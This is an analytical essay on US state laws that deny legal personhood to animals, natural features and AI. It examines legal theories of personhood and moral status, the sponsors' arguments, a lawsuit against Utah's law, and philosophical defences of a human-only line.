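# Personhood bills that separate humans from nonhumans, and the idea that moral status is all-or-nothing

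## Legal persons, rights and moral status

Legal personhood is the standing that allows an entity to hold rights or bear duties under a legal system. Depending on which rights and duties it has, a legal person may own a house, sue a neighbour or pay damages. Western legal systems largely agree that human beings have this standing once they are born (natural persons), as do bodies such as companies and states (artificial persons). For decades the subject was a minor topic in legal theory, but legislatures have since taken it up. In 2022 Idaho passed a law that bars personhood for animals, artificial intelligence, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024, and other states have debated similar bills. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, the animal-law scholar Matthew Liebman (2026) interprets these laws as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and of nature,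 which have included lawsuits on behalf of captive chimpanzees and elephants.

The sponsors of personhood bills and many advocates for animals, rivers and AI systems want opposite things, but Ela Leshem finds in *Law's Shifting Circles* (2026) that they tend to share a binary view of personhood. On this view, a person is someone whose moral status is so high that they deserve the full set of legal rights, and everything else is a nonperson. The view is appealing partly because the word "person" conflates a biological fact, a legal position and a moral judgement.

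### Three ideas behind one word

"Human being" is a biological term. The jurist Hans Kelsen distinguished "man", a concept of the natural sciences, from "person", a concept of jurisprudence. He also argued that the legal person is simply the bundle of rights and duties that lawyers attribute to a human being, but one can accept the distinction without accepting that claim. Moral status is different from both concepts. An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone who mistreats it wrongs the entity itself and not merely its owner or the public.

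A corporation is a legal person but not a human being. It owns property, makes contracts and is liable for its debts, and in the United States it has some constitutional rights. It is doubtful that a corporation has moral status. Leshem suggests that any moral concern lawmakers show for corporations may only be concern for the human beings who make them up.

Slavery separated legal personhood from moral status. An enslaved woman in Virginia in 1859 mattered morally as much as anyone, but state law made her someone's property. Even so, the law treated her as a person for some purposes. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that a federal statute forbidding "any person" to steal mail applied to an enslaved woman. He reasoned that a slave had a twofold character. As property, she belonged to an owner whose rights the courts had to protect, and as a person, she could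 go to prison like anybody else. Liebman sums up the position as all the burdens of personhood and none of its benefits. That is nearly right, though the legal philosopher Visa Kurki notes in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that enslaved people in the antebellum South could appeal criminal convictions, and that Roman slaves could own property with a master's permission. The clean opposition between "slave" and "person" came late. The Roman jurist Gaius discussed slaves under both persons and things, and according to *Persona, Homo, Res*, a history of the concept, European jurists drew the boundary between the two only between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries.

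Most people think dogs have moral status, although dogs are neither human nor legal persons. American states began to pass laws against cruelty to animals in 1821, often to protect public morals and owners' property. Many such laws now protect animals for their own sake, but none expressly makes an animal a legal person. A cruelty law does not prove that dogs have moral status, because legislators who think dogs have none could still pass it. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought that animals have no moral status, but that people should avoid cruelty to them because the habit might lead people to mistreat human beings.

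### The orthodox view of legal persons

In 1909, John Chipman Gray wrote that the technical legal meaning of "person" is "a subject of legal rights and duties", and most lawyers would give some version of this definition. John Salmond, whose jurisprudence textbook dates from the same period, defined a person as any being, human or not, whom the law regards "as capable of rights or duties". Kurki calls definitions of this kind the orthodox view.

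Gray's "and" is misleading because, as Liebman points out, both men thought that either rights or duties were enough. Gray said explicitly that someone with rights but no duties, or duties but no rights, was still a person in law. Some courts, however, have required both. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal responsibilities. Applied strictly, that test would also exclude infants, whom the same courts accept as persons. Under a third definition, dominant in the civil-law countries of continental Europe, a person is someone with the *capacity* for rights. This capacity is a legal status, not a mental ability, so a newborn has it as fully as an adult.

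Two features of the orthodox view matter for the argument over the bills. First, it does not limit personhood by biology. Gray was willing to discuss gods, animals and inanimate things as possible persons, since one legal system or another had at some time given them rights or imposed duties on them, and the philosopher Richard Tur later called legal personhood an "empty slot" for anything that can have rights or duties. Second, although the view is binary, it does not imply that all persons have the same rights. Lawyers who hold it usually divide the world into persons and things with no third category, a division that Kurki traces to Renaissance jurists, with later help from Kant, Hegel and the German scholar Friedrich Carl von Savigny. But on the version that Gray and Salmond favoured, a single legal right is enough to make an entity a person, so personhood implies almost nothing about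 the entity's other rights.

### What it takes to hold a right

If persons are whatever has rights or duties, then what counts as a person depends partly on what counts as having a right. The usual starting point is Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who in 1913 separated several meanings of the word "right". Suppose Jane can see her neighbour's garden from her house. She has a "right" to look, but the neighbour may put up a tall fence, because he owes her no duty to keep the view open. Lawyers now call this kind of right a liberty. With a claim-right, somebody else has a corresponding duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim-right to payment.

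Two theories explain why Maria's duty to pay is owed to Ali and is not just a duty she has. On the *will theory*, it is owed to Ali because he controls it and can choose whether to demand payment or let the debt go. On the *interest theory*, it is owed to him because it serves his interests, since it is normally good for people to get their money. The two theories give the same result for an adult creditor and different results for anyone who has interests but cannot make legal choices.

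On the will theory, infants have no rights because they cannot demand or waive anything. Since they bear no legal duties either, the orthodox view implies that they are not legal persons, yet every modern court holds that they are. On the interest theory, infants do have rights, because many duties serve their interests, but dogs have rights too. A statute that forbids beating dogs imposes a duty that serves the dog's interest in not suffering, so the dog has a right. The orthodox definition then makes the dog a legal person, which courts deny. If the courts are correct, either some legal persons have no rights or some nonpersons have them, and the orthodox view allows neither. Kurki's earlier chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* argues that laws against certain forms of abortion also give foetuses rights on the interest theory, although most jurists would say that a foetus is not yet a natural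 person.

Defenders of the orthodox view have several possible replies, but each has a difficulty. The boldest is that animals are already persons, but courts in New York, Connecticut and Colorado have all declined to say so in cases about chimpanzees or elephants. A more modest reply is that cruelty laws give animals no rights because the laws exist for the public's benefit. This fits the early statutes better than the recent ones. In 2014 Oregon's highest court read the state's law as protecting individual animals themselves, though it later vacated the decision on procedural grounds. A will theorist might instead say that the infant does have rights because a guardian makes the choices, but by that reasoning a dog would also have rights if a legislature appointed a guardian for it.

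The capacity version looks more promising because it lets lawyers say that infants have the legal capacity for rights and dogs lack it. Kurki answers that this makes sense mainly in private law, where granting someone "capacity" makes it possible for them to enter contracts and own property. In criminal law, once legislators make it a crime to assault some being, that being has a right against assault (on the interest theory), and first declaring it capable of rights would have added nothing.

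Kurki concedes that animals now have only what the legal scholar Saskia Stucki calls "simple" rights, not "fundamental" ones. Simple rights are enough to create the dilemma. It shows that a definition of legal personhood, the leading theories of rights and some firm convictions about who is a person conflict, but it leaves open which of them to give up. Kurki gives up the definition and treats legal personhood as a cluster of separable rights, duties and powers. Given the dilemma, it seems hard to maintain that courts decide who is a person by checking whether the candidate has any rights.

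### Whether something matters, and how much

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status when there are moral reasons, for its own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. A fingernail has no moral status, so nobody needs to justify clipping it and throwing it away. Philosophers disagree about what moral status involves. For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, it means that the entity's pleasure and pain count toward that total. Most others add that the entity has a claim on us that can hold even when ignoring it would produce the best overall outcome, and that ignoring this claim wrongs the entity.

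Many writers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. But the two ideas are different, since sentience is a fact about a creature's inner life. Someone can coherently hold that a tree matters for its own sake even though it feels nothing or, like Kant, that a dog feels pain but has no moral status.

*Full* moral status is the highest kind. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer, even to greatly benefit others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly. All beings with full moral status have it equally. The usual term for such a being, "moral person", is unfortunate because other writers use it for anyone capable of acting on moral reasons, and Leshem uses it for anything with any moral status.

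*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that theories of moral status have to explain both whether an entity matters and how much, and that the properties they usually appeal to, including sentience, come in degrees. Some philosophers hold that moral status also comes in degrees, with a dog below a human adult and a fish below the dog. Others recognise only one status, which a being has entirely or not at all, but they disagree about which beings have it. Kant limited it to beings with rational autonomy, while Tom Regan, the American philosopher of animal rights, extended it to animals with memory, a sense of the future and a welfare of their own.

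One cannot infer a being's rights from its moral status, or its status from its rights. On the ordinary view, a seven-year-old has full moral status but no right to vote, and her parents may overrule her about bedtime. Most people would pull an adult from a burning house before a rabbit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring from this that the adult has higher status. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both think that death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for an ordinary human adult. If they are right, the size of the loss could by itself explain why we should save the adult, even if the two had the same status. (McMahan believes on other grounds that they do not.) Special relationships can also strengthen our reasons not to harm someone without changing that person's moral status, as when a mother has stronger reasons than a stranger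 not to kill her child.

### Three claims that can stand alone

The binary picture of personhood combines three claims. First, personhood is all-or-nothing, so a being has either the full set of rights or none of them. Second, only human beings are persons, usually with an exception for corporations. Third, legal status follows moral status, so the law's persons are, or ought to be, the beings that matter most.

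Someone can believe the package claim and neither of the others. A legislator might think that the word "person" in a statute must always bring every right with it, and also that a state may confer the whole set on a river or a port authority when convenient, whether or not the recipient matters morally. The second of these views is common among legal theorists, and Kurki calls it the "Anything-Goes View". Many animal-rights advocates accept the package claim and the link to moral status but reject the restriction to humans, and want the same full standing for more beings.

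A drafter can also accept the human-only claim without believing that moral status is all-or-nothing. She might reserve "person" for human beings to keep statutes clear, protect dogs under another legal category because she thinks they matter, and give different human beings different rights. Anglo-American law long gave people different rights in ways that few would now defend. Under coverture, a married woman's legal identity largely disappeared into her husband's, but he needed her consent to dispose of her land, so she was neither a full legal person nor a thing.

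The third claim fails as a description of the law. Leshem observes that moral standing is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood, as the cases of the corporation and the enslaved woman show. The claim is much more defensible as a demand on the law, since opponents of slavery could complain that the law had failed to follow moral status. But accepting that demand doesn't commit anyone to the other two claims. Someone who thinks that moral status comes in degrees, and that the law should track it, would give a dog a few legal rights, a chimpanzee more and a human being the full set. She would reject both the package and the human-only line, yet she would apply the third claim more strictly than the Idaho and Utah statutes do, because they still allow corporations to be legal persons.

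## What the bills say and what their sponsors argued

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican member of the Idaho House of Representatives, introduced a bill to deny personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and animals. This first draft, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022), has "animals" where the later statute has "nonhuman animals", so read literally it would have stopped Idaho from granting personhood to human beings. It also had no exception for corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects because they aren't alive. The House State Affairs Committee recommended the bill.

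On March 1 Nichols returned to the committee with a replacement, House Bill 720. The new bill corrected both problems by adding the word "nonhuman" and a sentence preserving the personhood of municipalities, organisations, corporations and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022. Liebman infers from these corrections that Nichols had noticed the problems.

The cut-off date is odd because, on a strict reading, the exception does not protect a company founded in 2023, which did not exist before July 2022. More plausibly, the exception covers *kinds* of entity, and corporations as a kind were already legal persons. Even so, if software makes all of a company's decisions, Idaho treats the company as a person but refuses personhood to the software. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because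 of this conflict.

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), the section that became law, is in a chapter on the parties to civil lawsuits, which suggests that its drafters were thinking partly about who can sue. It does not define personhood or identify who may not grant it.

### Utah's eleven categories

Utah's law is much more specific. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024), as Representative Walt Brooks filed it in January 2024, already had the definitions and eleven categories that are now in the Utah Code. The law forbids any "governmental entity" to grant legal personhood to, or recognise it in, anything in those categories. Five cover the physical environment: land, bodies of water, atmospheric gases, weather and astronomical objects. The other six are artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, real property (here meaning buildings and other structures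 attached to land), plants, nonhuman animals and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Biologists use "domain" for the broadest groups of living things, so the last category covers every nonhuman organism, including bacteria.

The governmental entities include courts, local councils, agencies that make rules or decide cases, and the Legislature itself. The ban on the Legislature probably has little force, since future legislators could repeal the law or pass an exception. The ban does constrain courts and councils, because they cannot repeal a state statute.

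Unlike Idaho's law, Utah's defines legal personhood. The term means the legal rights and obligations of either an individual or "a person other than an individual". The definition matters for corporations because Utah's law lacks Idaho's exception for them. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an advocacy group that litigates on behalf of animals, has said it is unclear whether the law affects corporations. Liebman reads the law as not affecting them, and the definition supports his reading. It presupposes that some persons are not individuals, and another section of the code expressly treats corporations as persons. It would be strange for the same chapter to define personhood partly by the rights of corporations and also abolish those rights.

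The definition is also relevant to the claim that personhood is a single package, because it describes at least two sets of rights and obligations, one for individuals and one for other persons. A person under the statute therefore does not necessarily have the rights of a human being. It is less clear whether a court that grants an animal one right has granted it "the legal rights and obligations" of a person.

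Both statutes exclude nonhumans from personhood, though they leave room for corporations, and neither declares that all human beings are persons. Utah defines "human being" as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, but it uses the term only to limit its last category of excluded things, so the law does not decide whether an embryo is a person. Neither text gives a reason for excluding nonhumans. A legislator could vote for both laws while believing that an elephant matters as much as a human being, if she thought courts should protect it under a legal category other than personhood.

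### Definitions, and bills about AI alone

A state can also exclude nonhumans by defining the word "person" in its statutes. Judges then apply that definition wherever the word appears in the state's code. Legislators can still pass a separate law that gives rights to a river by name, and a court may still be able to recognise a right in judge-made law.

As introduced in 2023, North Dakota's House Bill 1361 would have denied personhood, "or any right personhood entails", to environmental elements, AI, animals, inanimate objects, corporations and governmental entities. It was the only one of these bills to deny personhood to corporations. Like Idaho's first draft, it did not exempt human beings from "animals". It was broader than Idaho's law because the phrase "any right" would have blocked individual rights as well as personhood itself. According to Liebman, legislators then removed the prohibition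 and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. He does not count the result as a nonpersonhood statute.

He leaves out a 2020 Florida law for a similar reason. After residents of Orange County tried to establish rights for two rivers, Florida barred local governments from recognising or granting legal rights to plants, animals, bodies of water or any other part of the natural environment. The law reserves that decision to the state and does not declare who is a person. It goes further than Idaho's in one respect, because a Florida county may not give a river even one right, whether or not it calls the river a person.

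Tennessee's law, which passed in 2026, concerns only machines and does not change the legal status of animals or rivers. Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, Republicans in the state's House and Senate, filed the bill in February 2025. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) defined "person" to include corporations, firms, companies and associations and to exclude AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine". It would also have defined "human being", "life" and "natural person". The enacted law's official caption, reproduced by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, mentions only the definition of "person", so legislators seem to have dropped the other three.

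Bills proposed in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington copy Utah's list. Others, proposed in Ohio, Missouri, Oklahoma and Wisconsin, deny AI systems personhood and also declare that they are not sentient. The declaration offers a possible moral reason for the exclusion, which the Idaho and Utah statutes lack, and so suggests that legal status should follow moral status. This reason is incomplete, because corporations are not sentient either and every one of these states treats them as persons. A legislature also cannot make a system nonsentient by declaring it so. If engineers someday built an AI system that could suffer, the ban would remain in force even though its apparent reason no longer applied.

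| Law | What it excludes | Corporations | Floor votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 (2022) | Environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | Express exception | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota HB 1361 (2023) | Draft: a similar list, plus corporations and governments. Final version: a general definition of "person" | Excluded in the draft only | Both houses passed the amended bill | Law, as a definition |
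| Utah HB 249 (2024) | Eleven categories, including AI, land, water and all nonhuman organisms | No express exception, but the definition presupposes nonhuman persons | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | In force since May 2024; a court dismissed a challenge in May 2025 |
| Tennessee SB 837 / HB 849 (2026) | AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware, machines | Persons under the bill as introduced | Senate 26–6, House 93–2 | Public Chapter 781, April 2026 |

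### "Coequal" rights in Idaho

The sponsors' speeches went well beyond what the statutes require. Nichols told the House committee that personhood for water, trees and AI was making her rights, and those of her colleagues' children and grandchildren, "coequal" to those of animals and machines. In the Senate she added that organisations were using personhood to hand out Americans' rights under the Bill of Rights and the Constitution, and so "devaluing" them. She was assuming the package claim. If personhood doesn't bring constitutional rights with it, a river could become a person without gaining any of the First Amendment rights that an Idaho citizen has.

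Liebman, who opposes the laws, replies that no advocate would give animals exactly the same rights as humans. Some animal-rights writers want animals to have a right not to be property, others want bodily liberty or the ability to enforce existing protections in court, and a few would extend the basic framework of human rights to animals. Supporters of rights for nature are similarly selective. Christopher Stone, who made the classic case for giving legal rights to natural objects, wrote that the environment need not have "every right we can imagine".

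This is a good reply to the claim that nonhumans would get *identical* rights. But "coequal" could also mean that a nonhuman's rights would have the same weight as a human's when the two conflict, and some advocates do want that. Nichols had practical conflicts in mind. She said groups were using personhood to keep people from exploiting natural resources, and that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared personhood for farm animals would interfere with its business. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, an Associated Press report on the first bill, said she aimed to prevent efforts to protect animals or objects by giving them "some of the same legal rights" that a person has.

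Even one enforceable right, such as a river's right to its water, might be enough to block an irrigation project, and a right not to be killed would be enough to close a slaughterhouse. A rancher therefore has reason to worry about even a single right for cattle, whether or not he believes that personhood is a package of rights. To justify denying cattle that right, he needs an argument that his interest in raising them should outweigh their interest in living, and the package claim cannot provide one.

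Nichols's examples were much weaker than her practical worry. When a colleague asked whether nonhuman personhood was causing problems in Idaho, she conceded that nobody there was pursuing it and called the bill "proactive". All three of her examples came from other states, and Liebman checked them.

At the first House hearing, in February, Nichols had described an oak in Athens, Georgia, that supposedly owned a house and the surrounding property. According to local legend, a colonel who loved the tree deeded it to itself in 1832, along with the land within eight feet of it. The deed did not include a house, some people doubt it ever existed, and no court has ruled on the tree's status. When the committee asked in March for examples from other states, Nichols said that an orangutan brought to Florida from another country had kept her personhood under an agreement. Liebman found no such agreement.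 Argentine judges had called the orangutan, Sandra, a nonhuman person with rights, but an appeals court vacated that part of the ruling before she moved to a Florida sanctuary. Nichols's third example was a proposed robot brothel in Texas whose owners, she said, were "getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". A Canadian company did plan such a business in Houston in 2018, but the city council stopped it by banning businesses of that type. Liebman found no sign that anyone had suggested rights for the robots.

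None of these stories is evidence that an American state was about to recognise the kind of nonhuman person Nichols feared. Liebman treats them as a case of moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public alarm that grossly exaggerates a threat. Still, as Sandra's case shows, some judges have been willing to call an ape a person, and lawyers had asked New York's courts to free a chimpanzee and an elephant before Nichols introduced her bill. A legislator who thought those lawsuits mistaken could reasonably act before a similar one succeeded in Idaho, and would not need false examples to justify it.

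Lee Heider, who presented the bill on the Senate floor, warned that without it "you could be arrested for chopping down [a] tree", and that someone who kicked a cat might be arrested as though he had kicked a human being. But Idaho already forbids cruelty to animals and requires people to give them food and clean water, so kicking a cat may be illegal whether or not the cat is legally a person. Legislators decide separately how severely to punish it.

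His colleague James Patrick came closer to making a claim about moral status. He said that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". Most people would agree about tractors, which have no interests to harm. But the bill also excludes cats. Patrick's remark doesn't support that exclusion, and Idaho's cruelty law suggests that legislators thought cats do count to some extent.

Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols why corporations should be persons if other nonhuman entities could not. Nichols answered only that the bill would not interfere with corporate personhood. She could have added that corporations, unlike rivers, are a means for people to act together. Miller (2022) also leaves the exception for corporations unexplained in *House Bill 720*, an analyst's note for the Idaho Freedom Index, which scores bills for an advocacy group. Miller wrote that the bill would reserve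 personhood and its rights "exclusively to human beings", and then that it did not apply to the legal status of municipalities, organisations and businesses. Both statements can be true only if "personhood" in the first means something narrower than legal personhood.

### The cow and the lake in Utah

Brooks said the idea for Utah's bill came from a constituent and that he laughed when he first heard it. Then he looked up the subject online and concluded that lawyers and environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. He told his colleagues about a river in Brazil, dairy cows, and Happy, an elephant whose lawyers had petitioned for her release from the Bronx Zoo. He compared the bill to laws that define "boy" and "girl" because he thought legislators would face a similar dispute over "person" unless they defined it first.

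Brooks told a Senate committee that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". This states the human-only claim plainly, but it does not describe the bill, whose definition includes persons "other than an individual" and so cannot make "person" mean "human being". Brooks also said that Happy's lawyers wanted to call her a human being. They had asked for an order of habeas corpus, the procedure by which courts decide whether someone's confinement is lawful, and their argument that an elephant could have a right to liberty did not require her to be human. On the House floor, Brooks added the package claim, saying that the bill would clarify what a human person is and "those rights that come along with it".

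Some supporters instead wanted the law to express the special standing of human beings. Karen Andrews, one of Brooks's constituents, said that if "person" came to include lakes and rodents, "you're going to change what humanity is". Maryann Christensen, a conservative activist, wanted people to see themselves as stewards of nature, not its equals. Both were arguing that legal status should follow moral status, which is the third claim, and that human beings rank highest. Neither argument depended on the package claim. Christensen's stewards, for example, could give a lake several legal rights and still consider themselves superior to it, although she would presumably object to calling the lake a person.

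Representative Norm Thurston was more worried about administration. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* quotes him as saying that personhood was "not the right tool". He said that Utah had other ways to protect animals, and that giving them a person's rights would create "a whole morass of problems", including guardianship. His objection is compatible with almost any view of how much animals matter. It is also weaker than he suggested, because infants and corporations also need someone to act for them, and courts have long managed that. It is harder to decide who may represent a lake when a farmers' association and a conservation group both claim to know what is good for it.

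Senator Michael Kennedy asked the bill's opponents, "How do you give a cow a driver's license or the right to vote?" His argument depends on personhood including both, but young children and companies are legal persons and cannot vote or drive. The question does show that some legal rights make no sense for a cow, which her advocates accept.

Kennedy then said that corporations had "certain rights" but were not persons. Liebman points out that this is wrong, because federal law and the law of every state recognise them as legal persons. But the mistake follows from the package claim. If a person must have the full set of human rights, then a corporation, which lacks many of them, is not a person and must hold its rights in some other way.

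Kennedy said the same of the Great Salt Lake, which has been drying out. He suggested that the Legislature could give it a right to "proliferate" and "be functional" without giving it "rights to be a person". So he accepted the package claim about the *word* "person" but rejected it about rights themselves. On the orthodox definition, a lake with a legal right would already be a person, so Kennedy's distinction would not hold. On his own usage, he and the opponents might agree about everything the lake should have and disagree only about whether to call it a person.

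The bill Kennedy was defending may still conflict with his own suggestion. A lake that could go to court to defend its right to be functional would have some of the rights of "a person other than an individual", and the bill forbids the Legislature, among others, from granting those rights to a body of water. The definition is ambiguous about whether one or two such rights amount to "legal personhood". If they do, the Legislature would have to amend the law before it could do what Kennedy described.

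Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing. Nan Seymour, of the group Save Our Great Salt Lake, argued that rights for nature had helped restore ecosystems elsewhere and that the bill would obstruct such restoration. Sadie Braddock, a master's student, cited a survey in which 60 percent of Utahns somewhat or strongly supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake. The survey is evidence of support for rights, but not necessarily for personhood, since respondents who agreed with Kennedy could have answered yes. At the later Senate hearing, John Meier described personhood as a practical way to have an entity's interests represented in court, which corporations already have. The Senate then passed the bill without debate.

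### Politics, religion and the Tennessee vote

In Idaho and Utah, the floor votes divided almost entirely by party. Liebman counts 34 Democratic votes against the two bills and 3 in favour, and 5 Republican votes against. He connects this split to conservative opposition to animal rights and environmentalism, and to the Christian belief that God made humans in his image. On a questionnaire, Brooks named the Bible as a book that would explain his political philosophy.

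Religious conviction may well explain why these legislators sponsored the bills, but that doesn't show the bills are mistaken, just as the religious convictions of many abolitionists didn't count against abolition. Believing that humans are made in God's image also doesn't require anyone to support these bills, since Liebman himself mentions a Christian case for animal rights.

Tennessee's sponsors used similar language about machines. In the Tennessee House Republicans' press release *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Pody distinguished AI from "God-created life" and said technology "is not alive in the way humans are". A rule based on life would exclude computers but not dogs or trees, so his reason supports a narrower law than Utah's. Tennessee did pass a narrower law. Reneau said the bill would protect "inalienable rights that belong to humans",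 which is closer to the human-only claim. The bill's treatment of corporations does not contradict that claim if she meant moral rights, which humans did not get from a legislature and corporations presumably lack.

The sponsors pointed to AI systems that companies had appointed as chief executives, to attempts to run chatbots for public office, and to suicides among people, including teenagers, who had become attached to AI companions. The definition is relevant to the chief executives and candidates if the rules for those positions require a "person". It does little to prevent the suicides, because a teenager can become attached to a chatbot whatever its legal status. Protecting her would require a rule about how companies design and sell such products.

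Only two members of the Tennessee House voted no. Perhaps denying personhood to AI is less divisive than denying it to animals and rivers, for which organised movements already exist. Opinion about AI may also have changed between 2022 and 2026, and one vote in one state is not enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

### The lawsuit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had represented Happy, sued Utah in January 2025. The group argued in its complaint that the law violates the separation of powers in Utah's constitution because it prevents courts from "even considering" whether a nonhuman could be a legal person. Judges develop the common law case by case, and the group claimed that legislators had dictated the outcome of cases nobody had yet brought. It did not ask the court to declare any animal a person.

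Legislatures change the common law all the time, which is a problem for this argument. The group conceded that legislators may "create, define, and modernize the law". To win, it would have to explain why forbidding judges to recognise a status differs from replacing a judge-made rule with a statutory one. Its best answer may be that the ban is broad, applying to every court and to entities whose claims no Utah judge has examined. Courts that rejected personhood for animals have repeatedly said that the question is for legislatures to decide, and in Utah a legislature decided it. Liebman thinks the quality of the debate there is a reason for judges to stop deferring to legislatures.

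In March 2025 the State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the Nonhuman Rights Project lacked standing, meaning the law had not injured the group in a way that would entitle it to sue, and that the lawsuit invited the court to make policy. It also said the group believed that animals are entitled to "legal personhood status with all its associated rights". The group called this a mischaracterisation, saying the lawsuit was about the powers of Utah's courts, not the status of animals.

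The phrase also attributes the package claim to the NhRP, which rejects it. *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* (Davis, 2025) uses the orthodox definition, under which one legal right or duty is enough for personhood. Davis, one of the group's lawyers, notes that Utah already treats pets as legal persons for one limited purpose, because its pet trust law ensures that money set aside for an animal's care is used for that care. Christopher Berry, the group's executive director, accused the law of enshrining a "common misunderstanding" that legal persons must have the same rights as humans. His criticism applies better to what Brooks and Kennedy said than to the statute they enacted, since its definition allows for persons with different rights.

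The trial court dismissed the case on May 8, 2025, on justiciability grounds, meaning that the dispute was not one it could properly decide, so it did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *The future of justice is not just for humans* (2025), an email to supporters that December, listed the lawsuit among the year's achievements but mentioned neither the dismissal nor an appeal, and it is unclear whether the group appealed. A habeas corpus petition for a particular animal in Utah might raise the constitutional question more directly, because the animal's lawyers would be asking a court for the recognition that the statute forbids it to give.

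## The case for one line around all human beings

The sponsors in Idaho and Utah mostly assumed that human beings belong in a category of their own. Philosophers and lawyers who agree have tried to justify this, usually in reply to people who think a being's moral status depends on what it can do. A complete defence of the human-only line would have to show that every human being has full moral status and that no other being does. Defenders have put nearly all their effort into the first claim, because they think the danger is in denying it.

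### The argument from marginal cases

Jeff McMahan has often asked his students why killing one of them would be worse than killing one of the squirrels outside the window. He reports in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that they mention self-consciousness, language, planning for the future and the ability to tell right from wrong. He cannot recall anyone answering that they are human, that they have immortal souls or that God made them in his image, though he allows that many might have given such answers on reflection.

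The students' answer explains why *they* rank above squirrels. It does not cover a newborn baby, or an adult whose mind never developed beyond a baby's. Philosophers call the resulting challenge the argument from marginal cases:

1. Human beings have a higher moral status than animals because of their mental abilities.
2. Some human beings have mental abilities no greater than those of some animals.
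3. So either those human beings do not have a higher status than those animals, or something other than ability gives it to them.

Peter Singer uses the argument to raise the standing of animals, and lawyers have turned it into a claim about equality. *Cognitively Impaired Humans, Intelligent Animals, and Legal Personhood* (Cupp, 2017) quotes a brief that the Nonhuman Rights Project filed in New York for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee. The group argued that if human beings without even a brain are entitled to legal rights, the court must recognise Tommy's claim to liberty or "reject equality entirely". Much of the opposition to the argument comes from the possibility that someone could also use it to lower the standing of severely disabled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that most of the philosophers who made these comparisons were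 arguing about animals or fetuses and were not primarily concerned with disabled people.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, doubts the second premise. She says she does not know what it means for a human being to have the cognition of a nonhuman animal. McMahan replies that a human brain develops gradually, from supporting no mental life to supporting the mind of a child more intelligent than any ape. A fetus that has just become conscious has less self-awareness, sociability and reasoning than an adult chimpanzee. If a genetic defect or an injury stopped its brain from developing further, this human being's abilities would remain below the chimpanzee's for life.

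This seems possible, though few people are in that position. Cupp cites figures showing that fewer than 2 percent of people with intellectual disabilities have "profound" ones, while 85 percent have "mild" ones. Many other people who lack ordinary abilities, such as patients in a coma, once had them or may regain them. Kittay also points out that some people with severe limitations clearly appreciate music, and McMahan concedes that if no animal can do so, those people may not belong in his comparison. But a few cases are enough for the argument. Anyone who believes that those few people have full moral status must find a reason for it that does not depend on what each individual can do.

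### The image of God

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image, and later gives this as the reason nobody may shed human blood. The argument based on this doctrine is that only human beings, among earthly creatures, bear God's image, and that bearing it gives them a worth no other earthly creature has. So every human being has that worth, including people who will never speak or reason.

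The argument that human beings are made in God's image comes closer than most to supporting a human-only line, because it picks out a single species. It also answers the argument from marginal cases, provided that God's image is not an ability. If the image consists in reason, as Thomas Aquinas thought, believers still have to explain how an infant bears it. Christian thinkers have differed about whether human beings can lose their dignity. The New Atlantis' *Human Dignity and Public Bioethics* contrasts Aquinas, who seems to think that a murderer becomes more beast than man, with Pope John Paul II, who thought that even Cain kept his dignity after killing Abel. An argument that all human beings have equal worth needs something like John Paul's view.

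People who do not accept the doctrine have no reason to accept the conclusion, but legislators must justify a law to citizens of every religion and none. Many religious defenders therefore offer a second argument. In *Natural Law and the Recovery of Human Freedom*, the Princeton legal philosopher Robert George (2024) argues that anyone who acknowledges the human capacities for reason and freedom has good grounds to affirm human dignity, whether or not they believe morality has a divine source.

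Even for believers, the doctrine ranks human beings above animals without making animals worthless. God calls the animals good before he creates Adam, and after the flood he makes a covenant with both Noah and the animals. A Christian legislator can consistently believe that a calf matters for its own sake and that a child matters far more.

### The kind of being one is

The most developed secular argument comes from Patrick Lee and Robert George. John Finnis, an Oxford legal philosopher in the same natural-law tradition, has defended a similar position. Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, wrote for a council on bioethics that advised the US president. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

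1. Full moral status must rest on something that does not come in degrees, or human beings would not have it equally.
2. What kind of being someone is does not come in degrees, whereas abilities do.
3. The kind that matters is a being with a *rational nature*, meaning a natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice.
4. Every human being has a rational nature from the moment he or she begins to exist.
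5. So every human being has full and equal moral status.

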